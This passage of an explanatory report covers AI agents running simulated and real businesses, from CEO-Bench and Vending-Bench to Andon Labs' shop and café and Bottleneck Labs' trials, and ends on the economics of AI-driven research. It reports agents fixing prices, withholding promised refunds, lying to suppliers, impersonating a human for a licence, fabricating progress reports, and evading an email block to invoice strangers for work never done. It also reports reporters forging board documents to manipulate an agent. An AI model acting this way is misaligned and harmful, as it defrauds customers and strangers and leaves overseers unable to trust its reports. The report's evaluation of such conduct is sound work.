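Alternatively, Chen and colleagues may have changed something that the agents use and the baseline doesn't. The baseline's identical score suggests that its part of the simulator stayed the same, unless they kept the old figure. The baseline never negotiates with business customers, for example, but GPT-5.5 searched its records of past negotiations for clues about what customers would accept, according to The Decoder. A change that made such clues less useful would reduce GPT-5.5's earnings without affecting the baseline's. A change to the harness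 or the instructions would fit the figures equally well.

Chen and colleagues have put the code online. If the June and July versions are both still available, running them with the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the simulator. Until someone does this or the researchers explain the revision, the June scores are best left out of any comparison. The July scores are more recent but no easier to check, and a change this large is a reason to distrust small gaps between models.

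### A vending machine for a year

AI agents rank differently when the business is simpler. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent spends a simulated year running one vending machine in San Francisco. Andon Labs also runs real shops with AI agents. The agent starts with $500 and pays a site fee of $2 a day. The test ends early if the agent is unable to pay the fee more than ten days in a row.

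The agent searches for suppliers, emails them to order stock, moves goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, for example by offering one deal and delivering another. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

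Andon Labs reports the average of five runs, which is a better guide to usual performance than the best of three. On 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, or 31 times its starting money. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 had $10,937. The gap between those two is small compared with the variation Andon Labs reports for each, but Astra's lead is much larger. CEO-Bench's July results predate both Astra and Opus 5, so they can't show whether either is also better at running the software company.

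The table compares five of the models that have taken both tests:

| Model | CEO-Bench, best of three runs | Vending-Bench 2, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | About $5,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | $10,937 |
| GLM-5.2 | $54,000 | $8,314 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | $7,524 |

Fable 5 is the best of the five models at running the software company, NovaMind, and the worst at running the vending machine. Opus 4.7 earned almost twice as much as Fable 5 from vending, but lost nearly all of NovaMind's money. Some of this may come from differences in score reporting, harnesses or model settings. But the two businesses also suit different habits. A vending machine sells its stock within days, so a careful agent that finds a cheap supplier can increase its balance by repeating the same purchase. NovaMind has to lose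 money for weeks before its investments pay off, so an agent that avoids losses will never make those investments.

Neither score therefore measures organisational ability in general. The vending test is more informative for a company that wants an agent to manage stock, while CEO-Bench is closer to the problems of a young business that has to invest.

In the vending test, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues point out that it may reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. For example, an agent could get a discount by promising to buy 500 cans a month for ever, then never order again. The suppliers' dishonesty in the second version makes bargaining more realistic but doesn't remove this weakness. CEO-Bench avoids it by using fixed rules. A business customer accepts an offer only if the product is good enough for the price, whatever the agent says.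 The disadvantage is that an agent can't win a customer by persuasion, as real salespeople do.

### Price-fixing and unpaid refunds

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete, each running its own vending machine at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores them separately. Such competition usually leads to a price war. If two machines sell the same drink for $3, either can win customers by charging $2.50, and the other then has to follow. Both would earn more if they agreed to stay at $3, at their customers' expense.

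Claude Opus 4.6 proposed such an agreement when it entered the Arena in early 2026, and its competitors accepted. The company's report on the model also describes lies it told in the single-player test. Opus 4.6 told a customer that a refund was on its way but decided not to send it. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, to get a better price.

Agreeing with competitors to fix prices raised the score in the simulation, but it is illegal in the United States, the European Union and many other places. A human manager who did it could cost the company far more than it gained, and in some countries could go to prison.

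The instructions partly explain this behaviour, because they make the final bank balance the only measure of success. Opus 4.6 arguably did what it was told. It may also have inferred that the customers were probably not real, and an agent that deceives others in a game won't necessarily do so in real life. But employers often tell managers to maximise profit too, and expect them to know that this excludes fraud, so an agent that needs every law spelled out would be a risky manager.

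Profit is a useful score because it is one number that no judge has to interpret, and it gives the agent a precise goal. Adding fines to the simulation would keep these advantages but might not change the agent's behaviour. Suppose that fixing prices earns an extra $1,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is $500, so an agent that only tries to maximise its balance will still fix prices. Raising the fine to $20,000 would stop that agent, but the test would then measure whether it can calculate the expected profit rather than whether it would obey the law.

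Test results would be more informative if they reported profit and, separately, conduct such as unpaid refunds, false statements to suppliers and agreements with rivals. Readers could then see whether an agent that earned $8,000 honestly had ranked below one that earned $9,000 by cheating. This would take much more work than checking a bank balance, because someone would have to decide what counts as a lie and read thousands of messages to find them.

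CEO-Bench has less room for this kind of cheating because its customers follow rules, but a milder form is still possible. Unhappy customers damage NovaMind's reputation, so treating them badly usually costs money. Near day 500 it costs almost nothing, because little time is left for the damage to reduce sales. The simulation also leaves out legal compliance.

### What the simulated manager still doesn't do

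The two simulations cover more of the bakery's functions than the workplace tests do, especially those that involve money and time.

| Function | CEO-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | No, the test sets the goal of ending with the most cash | No, the same goal |
| Dividing work | No, one agent makes every decision | No, one agent does everything |
| Allocating money | Yes, between advertising, development, support and research | Yes, mostly between products and suppliers |
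| Passing on information | Only through notes to itself | Only through notes and reminders to itself |
| Repairing errors | Yes, over 500 days | Yes, over a year |
| Trying new things or using what works | Yes, with customer groups, prices and channels | Yes, with products and suppliers |
| Dealing with outsiders | Yes, but business customers follow fixed rules | Yes, by email |
| Answering for results | No, bankruptcy only ends the test | No, bankruptcy only ends the test |

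YC-Bench adds some division of work. Its agent is the chief executive of an AI start-up for one to three simulated years and has to assign employees to jobs, meet deadlines and pay wages every month. It isn't told how productive each employee is and has to work this out from their results. It also chooses which of four technical fields to build a reputation in. The simulation is deterministic, so the same decisions always lead to the same outcome. This makes differences between agents easy to trace, but real employees are less predictable, and they also resign, argue and notice things the boss has missed.

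None of these three tests lets an agent invent a product. Chen and colleagues reduce NovaMind's software to a quality score because they found no reliable way to judge a proposal for a new feature. When the agent pays for a research project, the simulator waits a random length of time and then adds a random amount to that score, so the agent's own ideas for the software have no effect. Many real companies succeed because they sell something their rivals don't, so the tests leave out a large part of what a founder does.

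### Checking a simulator against a real market

Many of CEO-Bench's rules come from economics. For example, customers weigh quality against price, and bad experiences affect them more than good ones. Even if each rule is reasonable, the market they produce together may not be. The baseline turned $1 million into nearly $16 million in 500 days with fixed prices and one group of customers. In a real market, other companies would probably copy this strategy, and the competition would reduce its profits. In other ways, the simulation is harsher than real life. A real start-up with 10,000 customers and no cash can often find an investor, but NovaMind goes bankrupt when its cash runs out.

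A researcher could test the simulator with records from a real subscription business. Suppose the business raised its prices in June. The researcher would set up the simulated customers using only records up to May, raise the simulated prices by the same amount and compare the simulated cancellations with the real ones. If 5% of real customers left and the simulator predicted 40%, an agent could learn from the simulation to avoid price rises that most real customers would accept. The researcher would have to repeat the test with several decisions and companies, because a simulator could get one price rise right by chance.

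It would also be useful to compare agents' simulated scores with how well the same agents run real businesses. The correlation might be strong for one type of business, such as shops, and weak for another, such as software companies. The results would be slow and expensive to collect, because the 500 days that a simulation covers in one test would have to pass in real time, and by then the models would be out of date.

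## What happened when AI agents were given real businesses?

Since early 2025, several companies and one journalist have put AI agents in charge of small businesses to see how they cope. Simulated customers follow a programmer's rules, but the real customers in these trials can haggle, play tricks or stay away, and mistaken orders take up real storage space. The trials are hard to compare because the organisers gave the agents different powers and amounts of help. For each trial, it helps to know what the agent controlled, what people still did, how long the trial ran, what the business earned or lost, and how the agent failed.

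### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic and Andon Labs started Project Vend in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. They put Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of the business. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

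Claudius chose what to sell, set the prices and took requests over Slack from its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler. This first phase lasted a month, according to Particle's *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*.

The shop lost money, mostly because Claudius agreed to too many requests. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into discounts and free goods. After one jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the discount for Anthropic employees, it announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish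 soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At the end of March 2025 it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what caused this.

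The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, ran for several months and did much better. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had made many changes:

- It replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later with Sonnet 4.5.
- Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep records of its customers, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering.
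- It had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive, and a third designed T-shirts and other merchandise.

Nobody tested these changes separately, so their individual effects are unknown. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful. The customers, who were employees, were also getting tired of pressing for discounts.

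The chief executive, Seymour Cash, seems to have contributed little. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Similarly, the AI judge in the Remote Labor Index missed some of the AI worker's errors.

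People still stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and approved every purchase. They also got the agents out of trouble. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which American law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them it was illegal. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

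Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the set-up in their newsroom. One reporter forged board documents that suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The reporters got the agent to give away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The loss was only hundreds of dollars. The exercise tested resistance to fraud more than everyday shopkeeping, but it suggests that the profits at Anthropic depended partly on customers having stopped trying to exploit the agent.

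### A gift shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs next opened a much larger business, a San Francisco gift shop called Andon Market, in April 2026. It was managed by an agent called Luna that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. They told it to make a profit and spend less than the $100,000.

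Luna chose the name, the stock, the prices and the opening hours, and hired the staff. It works through email, a phone line, Slack and the shop's security cameras. People do all the physical work. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people also signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone, and that it takes broken tools and difficult strategic questions to a human "Board".

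Luna recruited staff through advertisements and phone interviews of five to 15 minutes, and offered some applicants a job after a single call. It rejected computer science students who had no retail experience. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, on the grounds that doing so would put off good candidates. It hired three people. The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found that it paid the man $24 an hour and the two women $22. Luna said the man had more experience. That may be true, and three people are too few to show a pattern.

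Luna's stocking errors were odder than Claudius's. It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that it also kept ordering candles. When looking for a painter for the shopfront, Luna picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with a location menu.

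Luna also scheduled no one for part of the opening weekend and found someone only at the last minute. Buying something can be hard even when a clerk is there, because customers have to pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they want. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes two doctors who visited while Luna was offline. The clerk wasn't authorized to take their money, so they spent about two weeks emailing Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

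### What has the shop lost?

Early reports of the shop's finances contradict one another. The New York Times wrote in April that the shop had lost $13,000 since opening, but Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says that Luna had spent about $13,000, which is not the same as losing it. In ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, Axel Backlund, one of the founders, says that Luna "is making a profit".

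Luna's own estimates make a profit very unlikely. Observer reports that Luna estimated monthly costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, Luna calculated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even. Its higher revenue estimate is only about $270 a day.

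By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. That is a drop of about $8,000 a month since April, including whatever Luna spent setting up the shop.

The true monthly cost may be higher than Luna's estimate. Andon Market's advertised opening hours totalled 56 a week. Staffing them with one clerk at $22 to $24 an hour would cost about $5,500 a month, and rent brings that to $13,000. That would leave only $1,300 of Luna's $14,300 estimate for stock, electricity, taxes and the AI model. SFGate's reporter wrote that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. If so, either the estimate left out much of that cost or somebody else was paying it.

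### Luna dismisses an employee

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Barmann (2026) recounts in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna once replied "STOP" when the employee wanted to leave on an errand with nobody else in the shop.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the policy had dropped out of its memory. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but the employee kept arriving late. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision. Pirate Wires quotes Andon Labs admitting that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Luna was also too quick to recommend a replacement,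 a candidate who had missed the first interview.

Lukas Petersson, the other founder, thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna made a reasonable decision once it had the relevant facts, but for months it didn't put them together. This is a failure to detect and repair errors, and a test that supplies all the facts in the prompt would miss it. The dismissal also followed a human prompt. The Next Web concludes that every important decision so far has done so, which seems too strong, since Luna chose the stock and the staff.

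When SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, there were no other customers. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he almost feels as if he runs the shop himself, with an AI working through a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor. He has had to explain to Luna more than once that an electrical cover in the floor isn't a loose coaster. He still calls Luna a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off.

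The bakery's list of functions shows how Luna and the people around it divided the management of the shop:

| Function | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Decided what kind of shop to open | Set the goal of profit; chose retail and the premises |
| Dividing work | Wrote the rota and gave staff tasks | Came in at short notice; ignored some tasks |
| Allocating money | Ordered stock and set pay | Fixed the budget and took on the rent |
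| Passing on information | Messaged staff and suppliers | Reminded Luna of its own rules |
| Repairing errors | Found cover for the opening weekend | Repaired tools; prompted the review of the late employee |
| Trying new things or using what works | Chose new products; kept buying candles | Planned to switch Luna to newer models |
| Dealing with outsiders | Dealt with applicants, painters and customers | Signed the lease; helped with permits |
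| Answering for results | Nothing beyond its own balance | Employed the staff and bore the losses |

Luna took part in more of these functions than the agents in the simulations did. It couldn't do several of them reliably, and Andon Labs kept the most serious obligations.

### Did business boom in Stockholm?

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona found suppliers, negotiated with them, managed the stock and hired two baristas, who make and serve the coffee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) bases that claim on sales of 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in the first two weeks. Observer gives the first week's sales as 10,000 kronor, so sales must have more than tripled in the second week.

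Part of that money came from unusual deals. One customer paid $952 in advance for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they make up about 27% of it. The café would still have to make many of the 300 coffees, so some of the costs would come later.

Despite the boom, the café spent roughly three or four times what it made in sales. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since opening, but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. It had therefore spent at least $16,000, or nearly $22,000 if its takings went back into the same account.

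Those figures don't prove that the café is failing either, because much of the money went on setting it up. PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit, for example, which isn't a loss if Mona paid it out of the budget and the café eventually gets it back. A better guide would be the café's weekly sales minus its weekly running costs, including the baristas' wages, after the opening period.

Mona's errors were much like Luna's. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall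 of Shame", according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). More seriously, Mona pretended to be an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it judged that officials would give priority to a human.

### Three days to make money

Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests agents, gave its agents much less time. Its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a trial in which an agent running on that model spent 24 hours in charge of a simple iPhone app that was already on sale. The agent had $350, an email address and full control of a computer. Its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

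The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. The agent's cash fell by $99.50. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, presumably because it also counts running costs such as model fees.

The agent made some sensible improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Websites blocked it as a bot. It emailed the founder of a patient group, who agreed to let it promote the app on the group's forum. When the website blocked the agent again, he agreed to post the message himself. The agent also sent unwanted emails to the app's testers. As the deadline approached, it spent $99.50 on a campaign to recruit 50 paid testers and encouraged them to buy the app, in effect paying them to become customers. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and ended by making the app free.

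Some of the failures were not the agent's fault. One of its payment cards didn't work because of an error that Bottleneck Labs hadn't tested for. But the agent also lost three hours because it didn't detect that its web browser had used up the computer's memory.

In the second trial, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to start a business from nothing, with the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Its report, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), says the agents sent a total of 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing. They spent about $360 of their money, and model fees added about $2,800. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

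Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered to audit people's software. When its email providers blocked it for sending too many messages, it got around the block by using Stripe, a payment company that emails every invoice to the customer. It sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for audits they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum to sell them a CV-writing service. It sent invoices in the same way, for a total of $81. When Bottleneck Labs found out, it stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices.

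Zero revenue after three days is weak evidence that the agents can't run a business. If each visitor had a one in 20 chance of buying something, there would be a 57% chance that none of 11 visitors bought anything. A person with $300, no reputation and no contacts might well earn nothing in three days too. The invoices are better evidence, because most people in that position would not bill strangers for work they hadn't done.

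### Colleagues who invent their progress

The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a start-up, HurumoAI, in which AI agents filled nearly all the jobs. He and an agent called Kyle were its two chief executives. Other agents ran technology, marketing and personnel, and Ratliff hired a human intern for them to supervise. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the agents produced a working prototype of an app within three months. The app wastes time on the internet for its users and emails them a summary. It had some users by May 2026, but the company had made no money.

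The agents often reported work that nobody had done. The head of technology once announced that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, when no development had taken place. These fabrications went into the agents' memory, and the agents later recalled them as fact. "10% of the stuff they tell me is completely made up," Ratliff said. If that rate is right and the fabrications are independent, a plan that relies on five reports has a 59% chance that all five are true (0.9⁵).

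Luna's memory failed in the opposite way, by losing a real policy. Both faults matter more in a business than in a short task, because people in a business act on notes written months earlier. Most firms keep records that an employee can't quietly rewrite, such as bank statements and signed contracts. An agent could check its notes against those, though a bank statement would not have shown that the improvement on phones was invented.

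HurumoAI's agents also struggled to start work on their own and to stop once they had started. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates, using up $30 of model fees before he shut them down. The rest of the time they did little unless he prompted them. They forgot tasks they had given the intern, and one agent dismissed her by voicemail, then messaged her as if she still worked there.

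### Has Skyfall bought a company?

In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI announced a more ambitious plan. HotNews' *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere* reports that Skyfall wants to buy an online business for up to $1 million and have its AI take over pricing, marketing, customer support and finance, with people gradually doing less. It aims to double the business's revenue in six months. Skyfall had tested its system on the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon, in which players manage an amusement park.

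Skyfall was still looking for a seller at that point. Even if it had found one that week, the six months would not end until January 2027, so the plan is not yet evidence of what its AI can do.

One advantage of the plan over the other trials is that a business with paying customers already has past accounts, which would show how fast it was growing before the AI took over. But revenue is a poor target, because a manager can double it by selling at a loss.

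### Would a person have done better?

None of these trials compared the AI with a human manager in the same position. At Andon Market, the rent alone roughly equals the shop's monthly takings, and Luna didn't choose the premises. A good human manager might have lost money there too, and would also have expected a salary. Petersson and Backlund said in April that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely.

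The individual errors are therefore more informative than the losses, because judging them doesn't require a control group. A competent shop manager would not put 999 toilet-seat covers on sale or look for a painter in Afghanistan. But reporters choose the funniest mistakes, and nobody has counted how many ordinary decisions Luna got right.

The samples are also tiny. Luna and Mona differ in model, city and trade, so comparing their results can't show which model manages better. Bottleneck Labs describes only one run per model, and Qwen might not have sent any invoices in another run.

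Publicity distorts the sales figures. Andon Market's website advertises its coverage in The New York Times and on NBC News, and some people visit because an AI runs the shop. A normal gift shop wouldn't get that attention, and the novelty can wear off, so early sales are a poor guide to later ones. Publicity also attracts people who want to trick the agent, a problem normal shops have less often.

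The organisers have reasons to want attention. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people have agents run their businesses. Barmann calls the shop a stunt, though he also thinks it may be an early sign of how real businesses will work. Andon Labs has published many embarrassing failures, which makes its accounts more credible, although such failures also attract attention.

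Several of the instructions also rewarded any money, however the agent got it. If one of the 50 strangers had paid Qwen's invoice by mistake, and Bottleneck Labs had judged the trial by revenue alone, Qwen would have won. The scores in Vending-Bench had the same weakness, but these trials involved real victims.

### Work that nobody counts

People made some important decisions, such as when to review the employee who was late, in the businesses that Petersson describes as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). People also did a lot of unpaid or unrecorded management. The clerk in San Francisco decided which of Luna's requests to ignore. Ratliff had to check whether his agents' work existed, and found that being the only human executive gave him more to do. The founder of the patient group posted an advertisement on behalf of an agent that couldn't get past a security check.

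Leaving out the work engineers do to support the AI can make a loss look like a profit. Suppose a shop earns $1,000 a month after paying for its rent, staff, stock and AI model. If engineers also spend 20 hours a month repairing its tools and correcting its mistakes, and their time costs $75 an hour, the shop loses $500 a month. The owner might accept that for a few months if the hours were falling, but nobody can tell whether they are without a record of them.

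Some of the help doesn't reflect a weakness in the agent. An AI model can't carry boxes, and in most places it can't sign a lease. Human managers also rely on accountants and lawyers. The useful distinction is between help any manager would get and help needed only because the manager was an AI.

### A fairer trial

A chain of small shops could run a much better experiment. It might randomly assign 40 similar branches, each with at least a year of accounts, 20 to AI agents and 20 to human managers. Every manager would have the same budget, stock system and number of staff hours for the year-long trial. A few more branches could serve as a rule-based baseline by repeating last year's orders and rota, adjusted only when something sold out.

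Forty branches are needed because profits vary a lot between shops for reasons that have nothing to do with the manager. Suppose that, after allowing for the previous year's results, annual profits have a standard deviation of $20,000. With 20 branches in each group, the experiment could measure the average difference to within about $13,000 either way. With one branch in each group, the margin of error would be about $55,000, far more than Andon Market had lost by September.

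The chain would have to tell staff and job applicants that the manager was an AI, but it shouldn't advertise the trial. Customers could deal with an ordinary clerk who takes cash and cards, because having a telephone recite prices tests customers' patience more than the agent's ability to manage. The chain should also either keep the same model and harness all year or record every change, so that people don't have to guess what caused an improvement, as they do with Project Vend.

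Everyone who helped a human or AI manager would log what they did and how long it took. The main result would be profit after all costs, including salaries, model fees and the logged hours of help. The accounts should include the value of unsold stock and unpaid bills at the end, so that a manager can't look successful by running down stock or leaving bills unpaid. If the chain had to stop an agent, that branch would stay in the results as a failure.

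Conduct needs a separate score. Inspectors could read a random sample of each manager's messages, with names and other identifying details removed, and count false statements, unpaid refunds and broken employment rules. The instructions should require the manager to obey the law and treat people honestly, as a human manager's contract would. The chain would need to review risky actions before they reached the public, and it should count every action it blocked.

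The chain could also plant a few problems without telling the manager. A supplier might quietly raise its prices, or the till might charge the wrong amount for one product. The organisers would measure how many days each manager took to notice. Luna took months to act on the lateness of an employee it was already warning, and did so only after someone told it to look.

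## What would such systems do to growth, firms and work?

The Organisation and Innovator levels would affect the economy in different ways. An AI manager that beat human managers in a fair trial would change how firms make and sell things, while an AI researcher could change what anyone knows how to make.

OpenAI's levels and Google DeepMind's frameworks describe what an AI system can do, but they contain no forecasts of growth, wages or the size of firms. Those forecasts come mostly from economists, and from company staff and essayists who apply economic theories to AI.

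### How research turns into growth

Ideas are an unusual source of growth because any number of people can use one at the same time. If a baker buys a second oven, only her own bakery can make more bread. If someone publishes a recipe for bread that keeps twice as long, every bakery can use it. The American economist Charles Jones set out an equation for the production of ideas in 1995. A common form of it is:

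Ȧ = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make the economy.
- **Ȧ** ("A-dot") is the amount by which A rises in a year.
- **L** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) shows how much extra researchers add. At 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Below 1 they produce less than that, for example because two teams make the same discovery.
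- **β** (beta) shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. At 0, the same research effort keeps A growing at the same percentage rate for ever. Above 0, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ × L^λ / A^β. More research effort raises it, and past success lowers it.

Ideas do seem to be getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore has to keep growing to keep growth steady. In the equation, the steady growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 3% a year, A grows by 1% a year.

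A country's number of human researchers can't grow faster than its population forever, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as it has chips for.

If AI made research effort ten times greater overnight, and effort then kept growing by 3% a year, growth would jump from 1% to 10% and then slide back towards 1%. This is because, with β at 3, the same research effort produces only an eighth of the growth rate each time A doubles. Technology would end up about 2.2 times as advanced as it would have been without AI. A single improvement in AI, however large, would therefore make people richer without permanently raising the growth rate. Keeping growth at 10% would require research effort to rise by about 30% every year.

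### The slow fifth of a project

The tenfold increase also assumes that AI speeds up every part of research. If it doesn't, Amdahl's law limits the gain, as it does at Anthropic. For example, a biology project might take 100 days, with 80 spent reading, designing experiments and analysing data, and 20 spent waiting for cells to grow. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, that part takes eight days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the cells would still need 20 days, so the project could be at most five times as fast.

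If all research were like this, effective research effort in the earlier example would rise 3.6 times, and technology would end up about 1.5 times as advanced as it otherwise would, instead of 2.2 times.

The calculation treats the slow step as fixed, but a laboratory has a much stronger reason to speed up cell growth now that it takes up 71% of the project. A simulation good enough to replace some of the cells would raise the limit. AI's ability to supply such replacements probably varies a lot between fields. A mathematician waits for very little, while a doctor testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years has to wait ten years or find a reliable early sign.

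### Can AI progress feed itself?

AI research is a special case because its product can also do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies Jones's equation to it, with A as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help researchers find still better algorithms.

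The question is whether this loop could keep AI progress accelerating without any more human researchers or training compute. Cunningham and colleagues call that a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

1. **The return to research**, meaning the eventual percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. They put it at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
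2. **The help from better models**, meaning how much research effort rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence on this.
3. **The gain in capability from better algorithms**, which they put at 6.5. An improvement of 1% in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points.

With those values, the second number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

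Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast, which is about what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points. With this estimate, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56, so an improvement of 10% in algorithms would lead to a further 5.6%, then about 3.2%, and the effect would die away.

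The engineers' figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the answer could reverse, because the 9% is an average over 16 points and the help from AI has been increasing. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is rising tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that figure is used in their formula and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

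The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what companies need to measure than for ruling anything out. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". METR later found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but that doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because a weaker loop can still speed up progress while a company keeps adding chips and staff.

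Even a self-sustaining loop might do little for the rest of the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin with narrow abilities, in work that a computer can check, such as making training code run faster. A model could become very good at that without getting better at running a hospital. A shortage of chips could also slow the loop, because researchers need them to test their ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work besides the final training of its models. Expanding capacity requires money to buy chips and local consent to build data centres. Opposition from residents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

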